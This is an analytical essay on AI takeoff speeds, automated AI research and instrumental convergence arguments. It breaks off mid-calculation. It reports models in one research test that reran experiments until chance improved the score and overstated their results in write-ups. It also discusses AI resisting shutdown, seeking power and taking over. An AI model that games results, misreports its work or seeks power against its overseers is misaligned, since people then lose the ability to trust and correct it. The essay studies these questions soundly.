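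Timing does matter for Christiano's test, however. Suppose superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and world output doubled over the following year as a result. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double between November 2023 and November 2027 at the latest. Growth so far has been far below that rate, so the takeoff would count as fast. This is not a prediction, since Christiano gave only a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that soon, and output might respond more slowly.

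In the same interview, Christiano said there was "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth". In context, he seems to mean that the transition would be turbulent and that people would probably have to slow it down, but a reader who knows the takeoff debate might think he is predicting a discontinuity. So using "smooth" in place of "slow" introduces a different ambiguity.

### How a weaker definition of AGI lengthens takeoff

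Cotra (2026) argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was 20 years or more than a century away. Now even many sceptics expect something they call AGI within ten years, or think it is already here, but they don't expect it to transform the world quickly.

Part of the explanation is that many people have diluted the term. Cotra suspects that those who predict AGI within a year or two often mean something milder than others do, which makes the period between AGI and superintelligence look longer. Suppose that two forecasters, Mei and Tomas, expect exactly the same events:

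- In 2028, AI can do most office tasks under supervision.
- In 2034, AI can do any intellectual work as well as the best human experts.
- In 2035, AI is far better than all of humanity at such work.

Mei calls the 2028 system AGI and says takeoff will last seven years. Tomas applies the term only to the 2034 system and says takeoff will last one year. Mei sounds more alarming about when AGI will arrive and more reassuring about what happens next, but they disagree only about which system to call AGI.

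A shift is possible here too. Mei might tell a critic that AGI is only two years away, defend the claim by describing the office assistant, and then say that we will have seven years of "post-AGI" experience in which to learn to control superintelligence. Most of those years would be spent with AI much weaker than a human expert, so they might teach us little about stronger systems.

Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology changes little, and then delivers centuries of progress in months, weeks or days. On the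 slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines, and the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, or just not to slow down. Cotra describes this as no takeoff at all, and the sceptics' disagreement with both other views is much bigger than the one between "fast" and "slow".

### Dated milestones instead of labels

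In 2026 the forecaster Thomas Larsen proposed dropping the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. Forecasters would instead say when they expect a particular milestone, or how far apart they expect two milestones to be. Larsen's examples were the automation of coding, of all AI research and of nearly the whole economy, and a thousandfold increase in the Earth's energy output. Larsen objected that Christiano's test draws an arbitrary line and that the labels carry unstated assumptions, for instance that in a slow takeoff people will recognize the danger or that AI will be easier to align.

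Some forecasters already name specific milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two that the AI Futures Project uses: a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that can take over AI research and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" that could automate all white-collar work. It also lists several other events whose dates people discuss, including the point after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. A forecast for one of these events isn't a forecast for another. Even with named milestones, a forecast can still be vague. Mowshowitz says that the first kind of AI will "quickly" lead to the second, but a precise forecast would give a number of months.

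One reply to Larsen agreed that "fast" and "slow" are bad names but defended the distinction behind them. Whether progress is continuous or discontinuous has been one of the main cruxes in AI safety for about ten years, meaning that many people would change their views on other questions if they changed their view on this one. The reply complained that asking for dates replaces a debate about how AI develops with shallow forecasting.

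Two people can expect the same milestones on the same dates and still disagree about how suddenly AI will progress. Suppose that Mei and Tomas both expect AI to automate coding in 2028 and all AI research in 2031. Mei thinks AI will take over research gradually. Tomas thinks it will be a useful assistant until someone discovers a missing ingredient in 2031. If AI does a quarter of all research by 2029, Mei will see this as a step towards full automation, while Tomas will be surprised. They will also disagree about whether safety tests on the 2029 system are good evidence about the 2031 one.

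Asking Mei and Tomas to date more milestones would reveal part of this disagreement. Mei might expect AI to do half of the research by early 2030 and three quarters by the end of that year, while Tomas would expect AI to reach both thresholds within weeks of each other in 2031. But they would have to state separately whether they expect safety methods that work on one system to work on the next, because we can't infer that from the dates.

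## Separating AI that helps with research from AI that builds its successor

Many forecasts of a rapid takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, but people also use that term for the everyday practice of engineers having a chatbot write code for the next one. Someone can therefore announce that recursive self-improvement has begun, defend the claim by pointing to this practice, and leave the audience picturing a machine that redesigns itself faster and faster with nobody in charge.

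### How the term widened

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the idea from Good through 27 later publications. The first to use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" is by Yudkowsky, who in 2007 described a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, in a process that might continue until it produced an intelligence explosion.

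Journalists now use the term much more broadly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applies it to "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", a description from Anthropic that fits any case where AI saves a researcher some time. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* uses it for models that keep learning after their developers finish training them. Such a model might learn a customer's filing system without getting better at AI research.

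Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that using the term more widely changes what follows from it. In 2008 Yudkowsky used it to mean an AI that rewrites the algorithm it thinks with. If such an AI noticed that its working memory was too small, it could edit that memory directly. Today's systems have no special insight into how they work. One of them might notice the same problem without knowing how to fix it, so it would do what human researchers do, such as curating data, tuning parameters and building better training exercises.

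Lermen thinks a fast takeoff is very likely in the first case but harder to predict in the second, where feedback is slower. The risks to the AI's goals also differ. An AI that understood how its own preferences were stored might be able to preserve them through a rewrite. An AI that trains a successor it doesn't understand has its own alignment problem, and the goals could drift further with each generation.

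Lermen expects both routes to end in humans losing control by default. But anyone who applies Yudkowsky's conclusion about self-rewriting AI to automated research is equivocating unless they give a new argument for it.

Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI is smart enough to design its successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, AI companies see "a compounding speedup" of their productivity. Even the maximalist version is weaker than Yudkowsky's, since the AI doesn't have to understand or edit itself. The prosaic version is a stronger claim than it seems, because it requires the speed-up to compound, and a speed-up can be large without compounding.

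### A scale from weak to strong

It helps to separate four claims:

1. AI writes much of the code that developers use to build AI.
2. AI speeds up AI research, while people still direct it.
3. AI research continues without people.
4. Each generation of AI adds more to the pace of research than the generation before it.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first because coding is only part of research. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher finishes projects only twice as fast. The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

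The third claim is ambiguous too, since research could continue well or badly. Cunningham's collection includes three of Cotra's milestones, which make the claim more precise. *Adequacy* is the first point at which AIs could make any research progress without humans, however slowly. *Parity* is the first point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. *Supremacy* is the first point at which removing the humans would speed progress up. The invented figures below show a laboratory at each stage, with its actual pace of research set to 100.

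| Stage | Actual pace | Pace without the humans | Pace without the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Adequacy | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| Parity | 100 | 31 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 100 | 101 | 5 |

A study of how much AI speeds up research gives an estimate for the last column, but not for the column before it, which is the one that matters for the third claim.

The fourth claim is about how the pace changes over several generations. Suppose that three laboratories each find that their newest AI has doubled the pace of research:

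| Generation of AI | Pace at laboratory A | Pace at laboratory B | Pace at laboratory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 8 | 2.75 | 2 |

Only laboratory A has a runaway loop. At laboratory B each gain is half the size of the last, so the pace never exceeds 3, and laboratory C had a single speed-up. Yet all three had identical measurements after two generations. An assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis" would favour laboratory A. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

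The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third, since an AI that is only just adequate might work alone and make very little progress. The fourth could also be true for a while before the third is, if people direct more and more work by AI. But Amdahl's law would eventually limit the speedup. If choosing directions is 5 per cent of the work and only people can do it, the laboratory can never work more than 20 times as fast as it did without AI.

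### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that can develop its successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

Their best-known figures support the first claim. By May 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

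There is another reason to doubt that eight times the code means eight times the research. Kwa, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, pointed out on LessWrong that faster coding can increase the amount of code only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half of an engineer's time, faster coding can at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now produce code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic reports some of this additional code, including exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup.

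For the second claim, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Two experiments come closer to the third claim. In one, researchers gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized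 models.

The other experiment tested research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose choice was better. The best model from November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best one from April 2026 won 64 per cent. These results show improvement, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a strong next step, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

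Favaro and Clark think Anthropic is probably heading for a future in which AI does much of the work and people still set directions and judge results. They argue that the evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because each person will be steering far more work. That argument supports a large speed-up. To establish that the speed-up compounds, they would also have to show that the human share of the work keeps shrinking, but they report that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

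### METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold

The strongest evidence for the second claim comes from outsiders. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they conclude that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this:

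- On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

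Taken at face value, these estimates imply that without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice it. In terms of Cotra's milestones, removing the AIs would cut Anthropic's pace from 100 to about 60. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for removing the humans.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

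Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better methods, and researchers speed up only the second part. If each used to contribute half, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

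The estimate is very uncertain, but it fits the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally. It supports the second claim but not the third, since a researcher who works ten times as fast is still directing the research. The point about easy discoveries also matters for the fourth claim, because if each discovery is harder than the last, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at double the old rate. AI could therefore keep getting better at research while the pace of progress levelled off.

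On 10 November, days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. This statement is easy to misread. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold can be met in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which would amount to the third claim. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

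Anthropic met the threshold in the second way, because it expects the doubling, not because it has observed it. It based the determination "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this, and that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is going. The announcement is therefore a forecast about the second claim that also hints at the fourth. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

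The observed speed-up was already close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported that it was less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private version of the same report that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

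### Tasks at OpenAI and a test of invention

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often OpenAI's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent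 of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

These rates support the first claim, and they support the second to the extent that the tasks used to take up researchers' time. They fall far short of establishing the third. Suppose a project has five tasks in a row, each with a 46 per cent chance of success. If nobody checks the results, the chance that all five succeed is 0.46<sup>5</sup>, or about 2 per cent. But if someone catches each failure and has the agent try again, and the attempts are independent, the project takes about eleven attempts on average. So whether AI can finish such a project without human checking depends heavily on whether it can recognize its own failures.

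*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialized chips and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable's method brought no improvement.

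Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more successful and original than they were. Two newer models failed to match the human paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training, which suggests that carrying out ideas, and not just having them, is a bottleneck.

This is the most direct evidence against the third claim, since it covers a whole research project from idea to result. But it concerns a single invention, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast. It also isn't evidence against the second claim. Favaro and Clark argue that most AI progress comes from scaling things up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and AI could speed up that work enormously without inventing a training method.

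### From a speed-up to a runaway loop

In the alarming shift, someone uses evidence for the first or second claim to support the fourth. They might say that AI has begun to improve itself in a runaway loop, defend this by citing METR's factor of 1.9, and then keep saying it. The factor compares one period with an earlier one, so laboratories A, B and C could all have reported it.

Careful writers state the missing premise. Cotra writes in a subtitle that *if* acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise calls it a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and allows that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit bottlenecks. Neither writer is shifting between readings, but a reader who repeats the conclusion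 without the condition may be.

Mowshowitz also writes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way". METR likewise saw no obvious obstacle to a further speed-up in the coming year. This is some evidence for the fourth claim, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, and the finding is about one company. Bottlenecks also sometimes become obvious only when progress reaches them.

The shift is even easier to make when a forecast of one claim appears next to evidence for another. *Behind the Curtain* reports Anthropic's "early signs" of AI "building itself" together with Clark's estimate of at least a 60 per cent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The early signs are of AI speeding up research, while the forecast is about AI doing that research alone. Clark's own newsletter has a similar gap. According to Cunningham, the headline of *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026)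 is that AI systems "are about to start building themselves", but one of Clark's conclusions is that AI has automated a major part of the research, "speeding up all the humans that work on it".

### From an open loop to no important change

The opposite shift is to move from the true claim that people still direct AI research to the conclusion that nothing important has changed. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a commentary on Anthropic's June figures, comes close to this. It accepts that AI has made programmers far more productive, but calls recursive self-improvement "distant" and defines it as a loop that never stops once it begins. It then dismisses fears about AI as unrealistic at best and recommends improving the technology as quickly as possible.

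That recommendation doesn't follow even if the endless loop is distant. A doubled pace halves the time that researchers and governments have to prepare for any given level of AI, even if the pace never doubles again. The recommendation would need an argument that this is safe, or that the speed-up will soon fade. In support of the second claim, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that limits on computing power, or the need to collect data from real-world experiments, could slow progress even if agents learn to be creative. Narayanan and Kapoor also emphasize bottlenecks outside the laboratory.

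AI companies can make the same mistake. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If a company watches only for a model that can replace all its researchers, it may not notice when those researchers, though still nominally in charge, can no longer follow what their AI is doing. Anthropic now recognizes this danger, warning in its November filing that as Claude speeds up the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people may find them difficult to understand and control.

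## Separating what is useful to an AI from what it will pursue

If people can no longer follow what an AI is doing, it matters a great deal whether the AI has a reason to work against them. The usual argument that it does rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as money, computers and their own survival.

But "have reason to seek" can mean either that money and computers would help the AI or that the AI will go after them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds the same ambiguity in the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain something, and calls it a motte and bailey. The first meaning is easier to defend, but only the second is a claim about how the AI will behave.

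### Three claims in one sentence

Bostrom's 2012 statement of the thesis contains both meanings. Having certain means, Bostrom wrote, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across all sorts of goals and circumstances. Bostrom took this to imply that a great variety of intelligent agents will probably go after them. Thorstad separates the two halves of this sentence and adds a third claim, which the argument for an existential catastrophe needs:

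1. Some means, such as power, would help agents to achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
3. Many would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its power permanently and catastrophically.

We can call these usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit. Thorstad explains the difference between the first two with an example about money. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow adds that practical considerations can also stop someone from pursuing what is useful. Being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, but Gallow isn't going to try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail.

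An agent can also pursue something without pursuing it in a catastrophic way. Nearly everyone, Thorstad included, pursues some money, but few people rob banks. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the idea unappealing. Similarly, an AI that asks its operators for more computing time is pursuing a kind of power without endangering anybody.

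According to Thorstad, many later authors define instrumental convergence as usefulness alone. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) are among them. The argument they review in *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that advanced AI is likely to seek power in dangerous ways "under certain assumptions". This is a reasonable way to argue if the assumptions do lead from the first claim to the third. An advocate shifts between readings if they predict that an AI will fight to stay switched on but, when asked why, answer only with Stuart Russell's quip that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The quip is a good defence of the claim that staying on is useful, but it doesn't show how much the AI would do or risk to fetch the coffee.

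### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known attempt to state the thesis mathematically is a theorem about agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider every way of assigning rewards to the states and ask what an agent that collected as much reward as possible would do under each.

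A toy case shows how the proof works. A robot in a corridor can take one of two actions. Action A switches it off for good. Action B takes it through a door, after which it can settle in the kitchen or the garden. Suppose only the end state matters and the robot's rewards rank the three end states without ties. The table pairs each of the six possible rankings with the ranking that results from swapping "off" and "kitchen".

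| Ranking, best first | Best action | Ranking after the swap | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, kitchen, garden | A | Kitchen, off, garden | B |
| Off, garden, kitchen | A | Kitchen, garden, off | B |
| Garden, off, kitchen | B | Garden, kitchen, off | B |

B is best under four of the six rankings, or two thirds. The swap pairs each ranking that favours A with its own ranking that favours B, and some other rankings also favour B, so A can't be best under as many rankings as B. If the door led to 99 rooms instead of two, B would be best under 99 per cent of the rankings.

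Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. Roughly, if the options that follow B include a copy of the options that follow A, then B is optimal for at least as many reassignments of the rewards as A is. An agent that has been switched off can only stay off, so in many environments most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of end states, so staying alive is best under most reward functions, not only the game's own scoring.

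They define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Being through the door has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. This is a weak sense of power, since the robot has gained only a choice between a kitchen and a garden.

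Even in this sense, the optimal action sometimes gives less power. Suppose a long corridor leads to three rooms, while a nearby door leads directly to two of them. The corridor gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but a robot that dislikes delay will take it only if the third room is its favourite, which it is in one third of the rankings. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to refute the idea that optimal agents seek power by definition.

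The theorem is about optimal behaviour in fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues warn that real tasks are often partly observable, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents will usually gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

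So the theorem is a precise version of the claim about usefulness. It would support the claim about pursuit if we could treat an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible reassignments. It doesn't address catastrophic pursuit. The words "tend to" in the paper's title mean "for most reward functions". If we read them as a forecast about the machines people will build, we get a stronger claim than the one Turner and colleagues proved.

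Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli that covers many agents that are not optimal, provided that someone could point the same decision procedure at different goals. It is still a result about families of goals, "not facts about any fixed agent". In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered a case closer to real training, in which several goals can fit an AI's behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. They argued that an AI which learns one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument considers only goals compatible with training, rather than all imaginable goals, but it still depends on an assumption about which of them the AI is likely to learn.

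### Dreamland

Thorstad objects to counting reward functions at all. Suppose that action A in the toy case, instead of switching the robot off, takes it to "Dreamland", a sealed room where it can spend eternity counting sheep, goats or any of eight other animals. Action A now leads to ten of the twelve end states, so it is best under ten twelfths of the rankings. We should then expect the robot to lock itself away harmlessly, by the same reasoning that led us to expect it to resist shutdown.

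Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then we could easily remove the danger by giving every AI a Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sensible robot would value counting sheep and counting goats about equally because the two are so similar. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But if the number of end states an action can lead to is so misleading in Dreamland, it isn't clear why we should have trusted it when A could lead to one state and B to two.

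The number depends partly on how finely the modeller divides up the world. A defender might say that the differences between kitchens and gardens matter to more goals than the difference between sheep and goats. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals an AI is likely to have, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to hold without any such claim.

Thorstad also doubts that the swapped reward functions have much to do with what a real agent might have wanted. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who likes robbing old ladies. Such people may exist, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, three quarters of the possible rankings put a crime first, but that doesn't make anyone more likely to commit one. Training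 doesn't shuffle an AI's goals at random either. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Finally, Thorstad argues that avoiding shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. Resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't stop an AI that was trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't give us a reason to think an AI would try.

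### Turner's later reservations

Turner now agrees with much of this criticism. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describes the two papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regrets having misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power-seeking. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.)

One reason is that Turner no longer thinks of reward as something a trained AI wants. In modern training, reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. Training may produce a system that gets high rewards without caring about them, much as a child praised for sharing might grow up to care about her friends and not about praise. Knowing which actions would maximize reward may then tell us little about what the system will do.

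The other reason is that counting gives wrong answers about neural networks in cases we can check. Turner quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a set of worked sums. A vast number of functions give the right answers to those sums, and nearly all of them get most other sums wrong. If we went by counting functions, we would expect the trained network to fail on new sums, but such networks succeed. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so the share of possible functions with some property is a poor guide to whether a trained network will have it.

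Turner has changed his mind on this point but still worries about people building AI agents and giving them large-scale projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, misuse by governments and the concentration of power. The essay does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals. When a commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue goals in all kinds of circumstances, Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea". Developers have since relied much more on that kind of training, so the essay's reassurance applies to fewer of the leading systems now than it did in 2024.

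### Gallow's superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the advocates their most convenient assumption, that we know nothing about what a superintelligent AI will want. Gallow calls this AI Sia and treats its desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Even then, Gallow finds that different desires don't reliably converge on most of the means on Bostrom's list. If Sia only wants to fetch you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve its mind first would be irrational. More generally, if two complete plans have different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

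But Gallow does find three biases in what Sia is likely to choose.

The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's value averages over many outcomes that Sia might love or hate, so it tends to be middling, while a more predictable act is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the most predictable of three acts about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.

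The second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and changing its desires now would commit it to one of them. If it keeps its desires, it can take whichever it prefers. In a simple version where the possible outcomes have independent random values, the better of two beats a third two times out of three, the same odds that the robot had of preferring to go through the door.

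The third is towards acts that allow more choices later. Imagine that Sia sees a different prize each day for five days and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. It should take the first prize only if that is its favourite of the five, so it has an 80 per cent chance of waiting.

Gallow argues that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. An option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. The third bias, towards later choices, isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias favours Russian roulette. It is also unclear whether exterminating humanity would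 leave Sia with more choices, since other agents often force decisions on us, or with less uncertainty, since people would fight back unpredictably.

In an online discussion, one critic objected that Gallow's main result compares the wrong things. The critic imagined an AI that can either make a million small changes to the world or improve its technology first and then make larger changes. Any two complete sequences of actions may be equally likely to appeal to a random agent, yet almost all of the best sequences could begin with improving technology. According to the critic, this is what people mean by instrumental convergence.

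The robot in the corridor shows that the critic is right about this. It has three complete plans, which end in the off state, the kitchen and the garden, and any two are equally likely to come out ahead. Going through the door is still the best first step two times out of three. Gallow replied that two biases would compete in the critic's example, because more plans begin with better technology but those plans leave more to chance. Gallow found it hard to say which bias would be stronger. The critic thought one could design the example so that neither applied. Neither worked out the answer, so the exchange weakens Gallow's case against convergence on technology and resources but doesn't prove that AIs would converge on them.

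Other critics objected to the random sampling itself. Gallow assumes that knowing how much Sia likes one possible world tells you nothing about how much it likes another, but real agents usually value similar worlds similarly. One critic thought that only the distribution of goals produced by actual training is worth discussing. This objection is at least as damaging to advocates who reason from the space of all possible goals as to Gallow.

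### Why near-absolute power is different

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis, defining power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position lets an agent with random goals do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even take a small risk to get it.

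Survival roughly fits this description, because an AI that stays on can usually get much the same effect as being off by doing nothing, and it also has other options. This argument doesn't count end states, so it avoids the problem with Dreamland. Money and computing power also fit, insofar as they help with any goal.

But real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Becoming president gives someone many new options but closes off a quiet private life. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover all such cases and still predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can make any one of them three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows two agents' chances of getting an outcome they like.

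| What the agent likes | Ruling out one outcome | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| One of the ten outcomes | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the first position, and the hard-to-please agent prefers the second. We can't say which position a random agent would probably choose without knowing something about its goals.

This limitation matters much less if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is close to the best possible position for any goal, so an AI seeking it would face few trade-offs. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to AIs that could realistically gain such power than to AIs in a world full of rivals, where nobody can hope to dominate and trying to is dangerous.

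Even then, one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can get what it wants only if the others lack the power to stop it.

### Imperfect goals might be enough

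Advocates have a good reply to the bank robbery example. A bank robber gains a modest amount of money and will probably end up in prison, whereas an AI that could take over the world would gain almost everything it wanted, and nobody would be left to punish it. It might have some scruples, because its developers tried to give it human values, but it would still go ahead if it cared more about what it could do with the power than about people.

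A simple calculation shows what this reply requires. Let an AI's goals be satisfied to degree 1 if it takes over and 0 if it tries and fails, and to degree *s* if it never tries. Let *h* be how much it minds disempowering people, on the same scale, and *p* its chance of success. It does better by trying if

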